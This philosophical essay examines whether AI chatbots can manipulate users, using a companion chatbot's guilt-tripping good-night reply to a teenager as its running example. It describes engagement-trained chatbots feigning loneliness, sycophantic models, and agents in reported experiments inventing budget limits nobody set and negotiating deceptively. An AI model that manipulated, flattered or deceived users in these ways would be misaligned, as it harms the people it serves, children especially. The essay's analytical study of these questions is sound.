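Some researchers define functional intent by how a system selects its actions for their effects, without claiming that the system has a mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They want to distinguish a system that does something manipulative by chance from one that does it systematically to get a result. They also distinguish intent from incentive. Training gives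 a system an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise its reward, but the system may never learn it, for instance because it had too little data or training.

They describe two more precise definitions. In the rough form in which they give Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, a system intends an action if:

1. it performed the action;
2. it could have done something else; and
3. the action had at least as high an expected utility as any alternative, according to the system's own model of the world and its own utility function, which is a measure of how good each outcome is.

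The good-night reply easily meets the first two conditions. The model produced it, and could have produced "Good night, and good luck tomorrow" instead.

The third is harder to apply because the result depends on what we take utility to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the girl would keep chatting 40% of the time after the lonely reply and 10% of the time after the polite one, and that she would send 20 more messages if she did. If utility is the number of further messages, the lonely reply is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the polite one 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the lonely reply passes. Now suppose utility is how highly users would rate each reply, and they would give the lonely one 6 out of 10 and the polite one 8. The lonely reply then fails. The words and their effect on her are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a transcript which definition of utility is right.

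Knowing what the company rewarded in training doesn't help much. A reward shapes a model, but that doesn't guarantee that the finished model calculates the reward, or anything like it, when it replies. Chance also complicates the question, because a model that strongly favours the polite reply will still occasionally produce the lonely one. This rough definition also counts some replies as intended when it shouldn't. If a model were indifferent between two replies, each would be "at least as good" as the other, so the model would count as intending whichever it produced.

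Henry Ashton, who is one of Carroll's co-authors, bases his definitions on criminal law. His simplest one concerns intending a result, so it is closer to what we want to know, which is whether the model intended the girl to stay. It has four conditions:

1. **The system had alternatives.** It did, as before.
2. **It can observe whether the result occurs.** In a limited sense it can. If she stays, her next message becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next reply. If she leaves, nothing arrives. It can't observe that she is tired the next day unless she mentions it.
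3. **It foresees that the action will cause the result.** A model that has learned from a great deal of fiction may well encode that people linger when someone says he will be lonely. It might even say so if asked. But what matters is whether a prediction of this kind helped to produce the reply, and a correct answer to a question afterwards doesn't show that.
4. **The result benefits the system.** A longer chat might have raised the reward during training. In ordinary use there may be no reward to collect, so "benefit" has to mean that her staying serves some objective that the model acquired in training and still acts on.

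So the reply could satisfy Ashton's definition, but only if two things are true of the model's internal workings, and neither is visible in the conversation.

One way to test for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes too. Carroll and colleagues take this idea from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A researcher could build simulated teenagers who keep chatting after a cliffhanger but not when the model says it is lonely. If the model kept telling them it was lonely, it would probably be repeating a stock line from romance fiction. If it learned to stop halfway through a story instead, and went back to saying it was lonely with users on whom that worked, it would look much more like it was choosing replies because they keep people talking.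 The researcher would need to check whether the model switched within conversations or only after retraining, since in the second case the training process might be selecting the replies, rather than the finished model.

The other way is to look inside the model, as interpretability researchers do when they study what its internal numbers represent. Carroll and colleagues cite work on language models that were trained only on transcripts of a board game and seem to have learned to keep track of the board. To get similar evidence about the good-night reply, researchers would have to look for something in the model that tracks whether the user is about to leave, then alter it to see if the reply changes. The girl's parents can't do this with a screenshot, and an outside researcher would need the company's cooperation unless the model was publicly available.

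Even a clear positive result might not satisfy someone who holds the intent view. Joan has a hidden motive because she wants her family's affection, while a model that reliably picks whatever keeps users online may not want anything. Whether that matters depends on why we require intent. Functional intent is enough to distinguish manipulation from accident, but it doesn't give us anyone to blame. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they stress that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe.

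### What the law can treat as intentional

Courts can't see into people's minds either. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never a simple report on someone's mental state. Courts infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. The useful question, they think, is when the law should treat what an AI system does as intentional for a particular purpose. They propose five factors:

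- how far the system acts on its own initiative;
- whether it persists with a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design induces people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain; and
- how risky the setting is, for example because the users are children.

A system could count as acting intentionally under civil law but not under criminal law. In every case, people and companies would be responsible. Gervais and Nay say that if developers deliberately design a chatbot to maximise engagement or simulate concern, the law may treat the resulting influence as intentional.

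They support the first two factors with an experiment each. To test persistence, they gave an AI agent a programming task and then sabotaged its working environment with missing software, corrupted settings and the like. In fifty trials it sometimes gave up, but it never swapped the task for a different one. To test initiative, they had pairs of agents negotiate a hundred software licences, and the agents invented budget limits that nobody had given them. These results show that AI systems can pursue a goal flexibly and even deceptively. But the agents had explicit goals, and it is much less clear that a companion chatbot has the goal of keeping a teenager up. (Claude Code, an AI programming tool, also built and ran the experiments with minimal human steering, so they would benefit from somebody repeating them.)

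Three of the five factors don't concern the system's aims. A chatbot that is hard to explain, easy to rely on and popular with thirteen-year-olds would meet much of the test even if it produced the good-night reply by imitation alone. This suits Gervais and Nay, who want to decide who should pay or change the product. A philosopher who holds the intent view can accept all of this and say that "intentional" means something else in law.

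### Whether companies could escape by not looking

Suppose staff at one company see in their test results that a lonely-sounding farewell from their chatbot keeps teenagers online, and they keep it for that reason. At a second company, staff train a model to lengthen conversations and the same farewell emerges, but no one on the staff ever reads it. Two girls, one using each chatbot, get the same message and lose the same half-hour of sleep. On the intent view, the first company has manipulated a child, but the second may not have manipulated anyone. The view therefore seems to reward the second company for not checking what its model says.

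Baron's version closes some of this gap. In the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. By that standard, staff who knew that training for long conversations tends to produce guilt trips, and went ahead anyway, were reckless even if they never read a reply. Gervais and Nay add the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it. This would cover a company that could easily have tested its chatbot but chose not to in case it found something, though neither standard covers a company that honestly didn't know.

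Holders of the intent view can answer that such a company was still negligent if a reasonable company would have known the risk, and that we can blame it for negligence without calling it a manipulator. Similarly, if two friends tell you the wrong time for a train, one to make you miss it and the other because he didn't bother to check, only the first has lied to you, though you can be angry with both. Someone who keeps a dog that he knows to be dangerous is legally liable for its bites, and a court doesn't have to determine whether the dog intended harm. Gervais and Nay cite the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who similarly think of AI programs as agents that have no intentions but create risks.

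This answer works well for assigning blame but less well for preventing the harm, because the girl's situation is the same whichever company she is dealing with. If manipulation required intent, an investigator would have to prove what someone at the company intended before a rule against manipulation applied. Pepp and colleagues think that judgements about people's intentions are too fallible to be a good basis for regulation. Companies do at least leave emails and test results that may show what they intended. But a rule against negligent design would avoid the problem, and it is compatible with the view that manipulation requires intent.

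### "Manipulation-like" influence

In another chapter of the same book, Sven Nyholm looks for a way to describe the second company's chatbot. He follows Baron in treating manipulativeness as the vice of steering people in overly controlling ways by deceiving them, pressuring them or playing on their emotions. To have a vice, one must be able to act on moral reasons and take responsibility for failing to, and Nyholm doesn't think any current technology can. But he also doubts that technologies are only tools. A self-driving car, for example, gets from one place to another by itself, so it is an agent of a modest kind.

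Nyholm therefore proposes that technologies can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way. He compares this to a robot that shows the facial expressions of an emotion without having the feeling. One of his examples is a sex robot designed to seem to love its owner. The owner may end up deceived and pressured, with his needs exploited, much as if a person had manipulated him. Nyholm adds that people and machines can manipulate as a team. The machine may do most of the manipulating, but people designed it, monitor it, update it and decide whether to keep using it.

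Under this proposal, the good-night reply is manipulation-like whichever company's chatbot produces it. If staff at the first company leave the chatbot unchanged because it keeps teenagers using it, they and the chatbot together manipulate the girl. Whether the same is true at the second company depends on whether people who monitor the chatbot so little are part of a team that aims to keep teenagers using it.

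Pepp and colleagues consider the more relaxed option of continuing to say that machines manipulate us but treating this as loose talk, as when we say that a thermometer tells us the temperature. Such talk can still be useful if it leads people to examine what the machines do and who is responsible for them. A parent who accepted either suggestion could still complain about the pretended loneliness, the guilt and the lost sleep, but she would have to drop the accusation of manipulation against the chatbot itself and find out whether anyone at the company deserved it.

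## The view that a chatbot can manipulate without intending to

That parent could keep her accusation if manipulation doesn't require intent. On the influence view, whether the good-night reply manipulates a fifteen-year-old depends on how it influences her and why the chatbot produces it, not on anyone's state of mind. On Michael Klenk's carelessness view, by contrast, manipulating people means influencing them without caring whether the method shows them reasons. He thinks someone, or perhaps something, can be careless in this way without meaning to lead anyone astray.

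### Manipulation without a manipulator

Some definitions of manipulation don't mention intent. Barnhill's, for example, describes only what an influence does to its target. She may have been thinking only of human manipulators, but a chatbot's reply can fit her definition too. It can make a girl feel unwarranted guilt and lose half an hour's sleep, whether or not anyone intended that.

The philosopher Allen Wood is more explicit, and writes of "manipulation without a manipulator". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explores how manipulation resembles the Marxist idea of ideology, roughly a set of false beliefs that helps employers exploit workers. A belief such as "anyone who works hard gets rich" could keep people in badly paid jobs for generations, to their employers' benefit. If this is manipulation, it can happen even if nobody invented the belief for that purpose.

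Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts instead from the victim, and argues that a person is manipulated when an injustice explains their behaviour in the right way. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's beliefs would still have the same flaw, so Klenk concludes that it doesn't matter much what Iago is. The beliefs don't have to be false either. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how he came to think so. But if he had got the idea from a bad dream, his crime would be tragic but he wouldn't have been manipulated, because no injustice led him to it.

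On this account, the girl was manipulated if she was entitled not to hear falsehoods about what she was talking to and she stayed up because of one. Injustices usually have someone who commits them, though. Klenk thinks that technology can enable injustices whatever its own capacities, but someone who holds the intent view will want to know who wronged the girl, and may suspect that this is the question about intent in different words.

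### Why a streak of mud doesn't manipulate anyone

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, whose chapter on manipulative machines also describes Daniel and the stranger, point out that simply dropping intent from the definition would make it too broad. In their example, a streak of mud frightens Jane, who is superstitious. The mud has influenced her emotions for the worse, because her fear is unwarranted, but it hasn't manipulated her.

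They therefore say that a behaviour, or a feature of something, manipulates people only if two things are true:

1. It tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
2. It occurs partly because it tends to have that influence.

The mud fails the second condition because it got there by a splash and would be there even if nobody had ever been superstitious. By contrast, some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female insects, so males carry pollen between them while trying to mate. The flowers look that way partly because the resemblance fooled males in the past. No one planned this, but it isn't an accident in the way the mud is.

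Pepp and colleagues give an example in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short post about their chapter. An engineer at Instagram trains an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest people, and measures their interest by how long they watch. The algorithm then shows all sorts of American users far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer didn't expect this, but the algorithm shows these videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. Pepp and colleagues therefore think that the algorithm itself manipulates people, and they don't mean this as shorthand for saying that the engineer does.

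### Two chatbots with the same line

Imagine two chatbots that both sometimes reply to "good night" with "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely." Engineers trained the first on ordinary text, including a lot of romance fiction, and then on examples of polite conversation. It gives this reply in 2% of farewells because lovers in novels talk like that. The second began as a copy of the first, but its engineers trained it further, rewarding it for longer conversations.

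Suppose (the numbers are invented) that users send six more messages on average after the lonely line and one more after a polite goodnight. When the second model happens to produce the lonely line in training, it tends to get a higher score, and the training software makes the line a little more likely. By the end of training, the model uses the line in 30% of farewells.

Suppose guilt had no effect, so people who read the lonely line left as promptly as everyone else. The first chatbot would still use the line 2% of the time. The second would have stayed at around 2% too, because both kinds of farewell would have earned the same score in training. Its use of the line rose by 28 percentage points because the line works on people. Only the second chatbot meets the condition, though a girl would see the same words from either one.

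The example also shows why the condition is easier to apply to a habit than to a single reply. About one in fifteen of the second chatbot's lonely farewells would have occurred anyway, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. A parent with one screenshot can't tell whether the chatbot gave that reply because such replies keep people talking, but with the right evidence she could tell whether that is why it habitually replies that way.

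The evidence would have to show why the line keeps people and whether that effect made the line more common. The reward counts messages regardless of whether users stay out of guilt or amusement, so if they stayed because they found the line funny, training would have selected it for a harmless effect. Researchers could ask users why they stayed, or add a note that the program feels nothing between messages and check whether people still stay. To test whether the effect made the line more common, they could compare versions of the model from before and after the extra training, or train a copy without the reward for length. They would need the company's cooperation, but not a theory of the model's intentions.

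The first chatbot also raises a problem, because novelists give clingy characters lines like this one to make other characters feel guilty. The line may therefore be in the training text, and so in the chatbot, partly because it makes people feel guilty. A sensible reply is that the relevant influence is on the people the chatbot talks to. The novelist wanted her readers to enjoy a scene and wasn't trying to affect when the girl went to bed.

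A platform can also select for an influence without training the model. If its home page promotes the characters that keep users longest, a jealous boyfriend character may be shown to a thirteen-year-old partly because it makes people feel guilty about leaving. The model is only playing a part a user wrote, but the ranking system meets the condition in much the same way as the imaginary Instagram algorithm.

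### Catchy songs and second helpings

The condition may still be too broad. Radio stations play a catchy song partly because it sticks in people's heads, which it does without giving them a reason for anything. A food company keeps a recipe for crisps partly because people find it hard to stop eating them. If these are manipulation, then perhaps a grandmother's apple pie is too, since she makes it the way she does because everyone asks for more.

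Pleasure is a reason to do something, so someone who takes a second slice because it is delicious, or replays a song because she likes it, hasn't bypassed her rational decision-making. The crisps are a harder case. A man who keeps eating them after he has decided to stop is eating more than he would rationally have chosen to, which is how Pepp and colleagues describe the Instagram viewers. Anyone who agrees with them that Instagram manipulates its viewers should probably either accept that the crisps manipulate him or explain the difference. It wouldn't help much to say that manipulation has to involve some kind of communication, because watching a stream of videos involves little more communication than eating a bag of crisps.

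A chatbot that says it will be lonely is clearly communicating, so it would count even on that narrower definition. But the point about pleasure applies to chatbots too. If the girl stays up because the story she and the chatbot are writing is exciting, and training made the chatbot good at exciting stories because they keep people online, she may be like someone having more pie. Whether it is manipulation would then depend on whether she would rather have stopped.

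### Whether this is still what "manipulation" means

Someone who holds the intent view may think this changes the subject. Pepp and colleagues describe three ways to defend people who say that machines manipulate us.

People who hold this view may be right, if our present concept of manipulation already covers machines. Pundits, activists and academics say that algorithms manipulate people, and many of them seem to mean it literally. How people use a word is some evidence of what it means, although people also say things about machines that they don't mean literally. If our present concept does require intent, people who hold this view can still defend calling chatbots manipulative as loose but useful talk.

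The boldest defence is that we would be better off revising the concept of manipulation, whatever the word means now. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, distinguishes two standards for judging such a proposal. Under the narrow standard, a definition is good if it captures all cases of manipulation and nothing else. Under the broad one, its practical and moral effects also count. His example is defining manipulation as hidden influence. Exposing an influence would then stop it counting as manipulation, which shifts some of the burden from the manipulator to the victim. A company could print "This message may encourage you to keep chatting" under the good-night reply and consider the problem solved, even if just as many girls stayed up.

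By the broad standard, a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intent has considerable advantages. Engineers could test a model for manipulation before anybody used it, and nobody would have to search staff emails for evidence of intent. The drawback is that the word "manipulation" gets much of its force from deliberate manipulators like Iago. If we also use it for algorithms that nobody designed to do harm, either the word will lose some of that force or some people will get more blame than they deserve. Klenk says it is unresolved how much practical advantages should count against accuracy.

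### The carelessness view

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, says that a typical manipulator wants something from you and picks whatever method works best. On Klenk's theory, this is manipulation because the manipulator doesn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to you.

Klenk describes a fraudster who sends a parent a text message that seems to come from her child in distress. The fraudster wants her money, and would presumably be just as happy to get it with a true message. Klenk compares this with Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar tries to make you believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

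Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but he now prefers "indifference" because "carelessness" made people think of manipulators as lazy. But Iago plans every step of his manipulation, and is indifferent only to whether Othello has good reasons for what he comes to believe.

This view explains several cases that cause trouble for other theories. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells homely. The buyers may know exactly what she is doing, so the influence isn't hidden, but she chose the smell because it sells houses, not because it informs buyers about the house. The view also explains why Gorin's politician still seems manipulative to Klenk despite his good arguments. The politician would drop them if something else worked better. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on why someone says it, so Klenk doubts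 that software could detect manipulation from the text alone.

To apply the theory to a machine, we have to replace aims with functions. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk says that YouTube's recommender system only metaphorically "wants" people to spend more time on the site. But the metaphor has something behind it, because the system does optimise for engagement. That makes its influence non-accidental even if it has no intentions. And since it offers whatever video will hold a viewer, not one that she has reason to watch, it can count as manipulative. (The encyclopedia describes Klenk's theory as requiring a certain mindset in the manipulator, and his functional version is meant to do without one.)

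On this theory, the chatbot that copies romance fiction is not manipulative, because its line about being lonely does not have the function of affecting the girl, and Klenk excludes purely accidental influence. The chatbot whose engineers rewarded long conversations is manipulative, because its line has the function of keeping people talking and nothing in its training favoured lines that gave them a reason to stay. Klenk wrote in early 2024 that systems like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards any goal except predicting text, and he treated the second kind of chatbot as a future possibility. He was too cautious, because companies were already training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies.

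The theory also applies to designers, and in their case it doesn't need to refer to functions. Klenk discusses software that shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and automatically keeps the one that produces the most sales or clicks. Someone who turns it on may only want an effective page. If the winning version uses a trick, he didn't intend that, but Klenk says he may still be acting manipulatively because he was indifferent to how the page influenced people. Staff who let an automatic test choose a chatbot's farewells may be acting manipulatively for the same reason. Baron would reach a similar verdict by calling them reckless, but Klenk asks why a particular farewell won, which the test's settings may show.

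### If no chatbot cares, do they all manipulate?

As far as anyone knows, language models don't care about anything. The carelessness view might therefore seem to imply that they are all manipulative, including one that correctly explains covalent bonds to a student. That would make the view useless for telling good chatbots from bad ones. Klenk admits that avoiding "an overly broad categorisation of generative AI systems as manipulative" is still a key challenge.

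The best reply is that a chatbot can care, in the relevant sense, without feeling anything. A railway timetable has no feelings, but it lists the 8.15 because that train runs and passengers need to know about it. Similarly, if engineers reward a model for true answers that students can follow, the model gives those answers partly because they show students reasons, so it isn't indifferent in Klenk's sense.

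This works for models at either extreme, but most chatbots are somewhere in between. A score based on people's ratings, for instance, can reward both accuracy and flattery. Klenk says that the goal of revealing reasons must play a "decisive role" in the choice of method. That is hard to judge for a model whose training rewarded ten different qualities at once. He suggests comparing the chosen method with one that somebody would use to reveal reasons. The explanation of covalent bonds passes, because a good teacher would say much the same thing. "I'll be lonely" fails, because someone who wanted to show the girl what mattered to her decision would mention the time and the test.

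But the comparison would also clear Gorin's politician, because a sincere environmentalist would use the same arguments. So the suggested test and the theory give different results for him. They would also give different results for a tutoring chatbot that a company trained purely to bring pupils back, and that did so by explaining chemistry very well. On the influence view, the tutor isn't manipulating anyone, since it doesn't bypass their reasoning. On the carelessness view, it seems to be manipulating its pupils with good explanations, which is hard to believe. Klenk could reply that if flattery ever brought more pupils back, the next round of training would produce flattery. That is a good reason to worry about the company's methods, but it seems odd to say that a boy who now understands covalent bonds was manipulated into understanding them.

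The theory also faces a problem that isn't specific to machines. A father sings his daughter a lullaby because it makes her sleepy, not to reveal any reasons to her. Unless we want to call him a manipulator, the theory needs to explain when people owe each other reasons. Klenk accepts that he has more to say about the ideal that manipulators ignore. This gap matters for chatbots because people go to them for comfort as well as answers, and a comforting reply such as "that sounds really hard" doesn't offer much of a reason either.

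### Whether AI should meet a stricter standard than people

Both views so far try to apply the same test to a chatbot as to a person. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people. He counts an AI's statement as manipulative if it leads the people it addresses away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and as deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Such conditions presumably include good information and time to think, but not complete knowledge.

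Holding chatbots to a stricter standard than people has an understandable appeal. A girl who makes her boyfriend feel guilty about hanging up affects one person, but a popular chatbot can use the same line on a million people in an evening. Policing guilt trips between teenagers would also intrude on their private lives, while making a company remove one from its product wouldn't intrude on anyone's.

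The definition doesn't depend on intentions, carelessness or the history of the line. If the girl would choose sleep after thinking over the facts, the good-night reply is manipulative, even when it comes from the chatbot that merely copied it from a novel. The kinder reply, "Please go to sleep, or I'll lie awake worrying about you", isn't manipulative by this definition, because it sends her to bed, which she would endorse. It is still deceptive if she believes it, and on Renzo's account it is manipulative if somebody intended it.

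A standard this strict will count some innocent statements as manipulative. A chatbot might truthfully tell a boy that a film lasts ninety minutes, and he might stay up for it and regret it. By this standard, the statement was manipulative if it led him away from the choice he would have endorsed, even though the chatbot only answered a question. That may be tolerable in a safety rule, where a false alarm may do less harm than a miss, but it is a strange result for a theory of manipulation. It is also unclear whose considered choice matters. A thirteen-year-old with all the facts and plenty of time would still have a thirteen-year-old's judgment, and might still want to stay up.

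Tarsney proposes "extreme transparency" requirements for AI-generated content and defensive software that would, among other things, add context to what an AI says. For example, the software might add a note below the good-night reply saying that the chatbot won't really be lonely. He thinks such software could help even against more powerful AI systems that pursue goals of their own. It would help less with a girl who already knows the loneliness is pretend and stays because she feels mean leaving.

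### Who is to blame

In their Cardiff University post, Pepp and colleagues identify the algorithm as the manipulator, but they don't think this excuses the company that releases it. Similarly, a restaurant can't escape a food-poisoning claim by pointing out that bacteria made the customer ill. Pepp and colleagues conclude that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing the algorithm, and they think we should worry less about what particular engineers intended.

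The influence view separates whether a chatbot manipulated someone from whether anybody is at fault. A company might spend months screening its chatbot for guilt trips and still miss one that had become common because it kept people talking. On this view, the chatbot manipulated the girls who received it, but whether the company deserves blame depends on whether its precautions were good enough.

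The carelessness view ties manipulation more closely to fault than the intent view does. On this view, staff who reward long conversations and never read what the chatbot says to prolong them are manipulators, because they are indifferent to how it influences people. Their ignorance might excuse them on the intent view, but here it doesn't, because it results from the indifference that Klenk objects to. The company that screened its chatbot for months wasn't indifferent, so it didn't manipulate anyone, though Klenk could still say that the chatbot functioned manipulatively. The encyclopedia mentions a related option, calling an algorithm manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. The months of screening could then mean that neither the company nor its chatbot was manipulative, and the girl would need another way to describe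 what happened to her.

Neither view gives us much reason to blame the user who wrote the jealous boyfriend. He may have wanted to entertain people, but he didn't promote the character for keeping them up. If the platform did, it is more plausibly to blame. Tarsney's definition applies to statements, so we can't use it to decide whom to blame. A regulator who adopted it could find that a reply broke the standard without investigating anyone's motives, but would need a separate rule to decide whether the company that runs the app, the developer of the model or the user who wrote the character is responsible.

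## The view that the charge is mistaken

Some critics of the accusation think that people like chatbots for ordinary reasons, and that worried adults have mistaken this for manipulation. Others accept that some chatbots have treated children badly, and object mainly to how legislators want to respond. The two criticisms need separate answers, because an objection to a bill doesn't show that the good-night reply was harmless.

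### People return to what they like

Alex Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that people go to chatbots partly because chatbots affirm them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), she calls "sycophancy" and "addiction" the new "boogeymen" and thinks a law against affirming language would remove what many users came for. She cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. She also recalls that when Meta let Facebook and Instagram users choose a purely chronological feed in 2023, many preferred the algorithmic one.

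This is a fair answer to anyone who infers from a chatbot's popularity that it manipulates its users. A woman who has had a bad day at work may want to hear that her boss was unreasonable, and the comfort of hearing it is a reason to want that. If she has chosen a warm, chatty style in the settings, she also knows roughly what she will get.

But the *Science* study poses a problem for Ambrose. If people prefer a flattering chatbot that gives them bad advice, we can infer little from their preference about whether the chatbot serves them well. On Noggle's account, the preference could even result from a mistake, since someone who thinks the chatbot is a good adviser will naturally go back to it. To find out, researchers would have to tell users how bad the advice was and see whether they still preferred the chatbot.

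Ambrose also says that most replies aren't sycophantic, and cites research by Anthropic that found sycophancy in 9% of answers from its chatbot, Claude. That rate is reassuring for someone who asks one question a day. A girl who gets fifty replies in an evening would get four or five sycophantic ones at the same rate, though the rate for her kind of conversation could be quite different.

Ambrose concedes much of the charge where children are concerned. She says that some features, such as rewards for logging in every day, "target children's inability to understand that they are being manipulated". One of her examples of a harmful design is a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user misses a day, which is very close to the good-night reply. She would rather parents switched off such features than the state banned them. So she agrees with the accusers that a chatbot's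 feigned sadness can manipulate a child, but disagrees about how much of the product is manipulative and who should deal with it.

### The quarrel over advertising

Philosophers had a similar argument about advertising. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with a passion "sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware". If advertisers create the desires they then satisfy, strong sales of a product don't show that anybody needed it.

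In *Advertising and behavior control* (1982), Arrington considered techniques such as puffery (exaggerated praise of a product) and subliminal messages. He analysed four ideas the complaint relies on: autonomous desire, rational desire, free choice and control. He concluded that advertising doesn't inherently or frequently violate people's autonomy in any of these senses. Five years later, Crisp replied in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* that persuasive advertising does override autonomy, because it works without people's knowledge and causes desires in a way that makes deciding impossible. According to the encyclopedia, Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence in a 1997 book to argue that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

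Phillips's argument is the most useful of these for assessing chatbots, because it distinguishes trying to influence someone from succeeding. A chatbot may try to make a girl feel guilty and fail, just as most car advertisements fail to sell her parents a car. An alarming transcript is good evidence of the attempt, but weaker evidence that the attempt changed what she did.

But his conclusion doesn't carry over to chatbots. The advertisements these philosophers had in mind were mostly the same for everyone and couldn't respond to the people who saw them. A chatbot's reply depends on what the girl has just typed, and perhaps on what she confided last week. Even if billboards have little power over people, we can infer almost nothing from that about how much power a chatbot has.

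Sarah Skwire thought that Akerlof and Shiller's way of detecting manipulation showed "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer". A similar objection can apply to claims about chatbots. Suppose a seventy-year-old widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening, and his daughter says that it has manipulated him. If her only evidence is that she would never spend an evening that way, she is belittling him.

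That seems right about adults, but it only limits what we can infer from a person's choice. If the daughter points instead to a message that begged him not to log off, she is criticising the message, not his taste. The point also applies less strongly to a thirteen-year-old, whose parents routinely overrule her about bedtime without showing contempt for her.

### Fiction that users choose

Much companion chat is fiction. The user picks or writes a character, such as a vampire or a detective, and makes up a story with the chatbot. People rarely object when fiction works on their feelings. Noggle says in the encyclopedia that playing on emotions in drama, or tricking an opponent in a game, may not be wrong at all, in which case it needs no justification.

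The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, defends this kind of use in *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026). EFF suggests that a family might think a chatbot helps an isolated teenager practise talking to people, or is good for "harmless creative roleplay". A parent on military deployment might set up an AI storyteller for a young child at home. Ambrose adds that one-sided attachments to characters are common and not harmful in themselves. Many children are attached to Elmo from *Sesame Street*, and some research suggests that such attachments let young people explore their personalities safely.

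On this argument, someone who sets up a chatbot character as a possessive vampire and then complains that he is possessive is like someone who buys a ticket for *Othello* and complains about Iago. The comparison works well for what happens inside the story, but less well for how the character's lines affect the user outside it. A woman who buys a ticket agrees to let the actor playing Iago stir her feelings. He doesn't ask her to miss her last train, and nobody would think she had agreed to that.

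Companion fiction makes this distinction harder to apply because the user is also a character. When a girl says good night to a possessive vampire character, she leaves the story and the app at the same moment, and a well-written version of that character would object. Suppose she then steps out of the story and types that she really has to sleep because she has a test. If the chatbot drops the vampire role and wishes her luck, the pleading was probably part of the fiction. If it keeps pleading, or the app sends her a notification at midnight, she didn't choose that when she chose the vampire. She also didn't choose the reward used in training, which might have made every character on the platform a little clingier.

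An adult could agree even to these tactics if the company explained them plainly, but a child's agreement counts for less. Ambrose accepts that children are worse than adults at telling the real from the imaginary, and that some may confuse fictional experiences with real ones. A ten-year-old who half believes that the vampire will be lonely hasn't simply chosen a story. Many seventeen-year-olds can tell the two apart as well as their parents can, so the argument from fiction holds more often for them. EFF's storyteller is acceptable for a young child largely because a parent set it up, and that parent agreed to a bedtime story, not to a narrator who gets upset when the child wants to stop.

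### What OpenAI says it aims at

OpenAI has also denied having the motive its accusers attribute to it. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. On the same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

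The commercial argument for this view is OpenAI's claim that people will subscribe "for the long haul" if ChatGPT helps them. That is believable up to a point, since longer chats cost the company more without raising a flat monthly fee.

However, OpenAI also says that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Sometimes people do return because a product is useful, but they also return to slot machines, and nobody can tell the reason from a count of visits. Someone may open ChatGPT every day because it explains chemistry well, or because she has come to feel that she can't decide anything without it.

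A company can track how often users return without training its model to increase that number, and OpenAI doesn't say that it rewards its models for return visits. But if staff chose between two otherwise equal versions of a model by which one brought more people back, they would be selecting for engagement, much like staff who use a test to choose a chatbot's farewell messages. The chosen model could flatter users even if the staff sincerely wanted to make it useful.

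OpenAI has admitted to a mistake of roughly this kind, saying that an update earlier in 2025 made the model too agreeable, so that it sometimes gave answers that sounded nice instead of helpful ones. The company withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback, and said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". The withdrawal supports OpenAI's claim that it didn't want a flattering model. The episode also shows why a statement of aims can't settle whether a chatbot manipulates people. OpenAI's sincerity would be a good defence on the intent view, but on the influence view it would matter only for deciding how much to blame the company.

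A year later the company made more specific promises about children. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. This version has break reminders, and parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours. OpenAI says the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Saying "I'll be lonely" would plainly break that rule, and a parent could show this with a screenshot without knowing the company's motives.

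The rule describes what the chatbot should do, and people will have to test whether it does. Teenagers can set the chatbot's tone to "friendly" and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm. In *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that a warm voice may affect a teenager emotionally whatever the chatbot says about its own feelings. OpenAI also did not make clear in its announcement whether it counts teenagers' return visits as a success.

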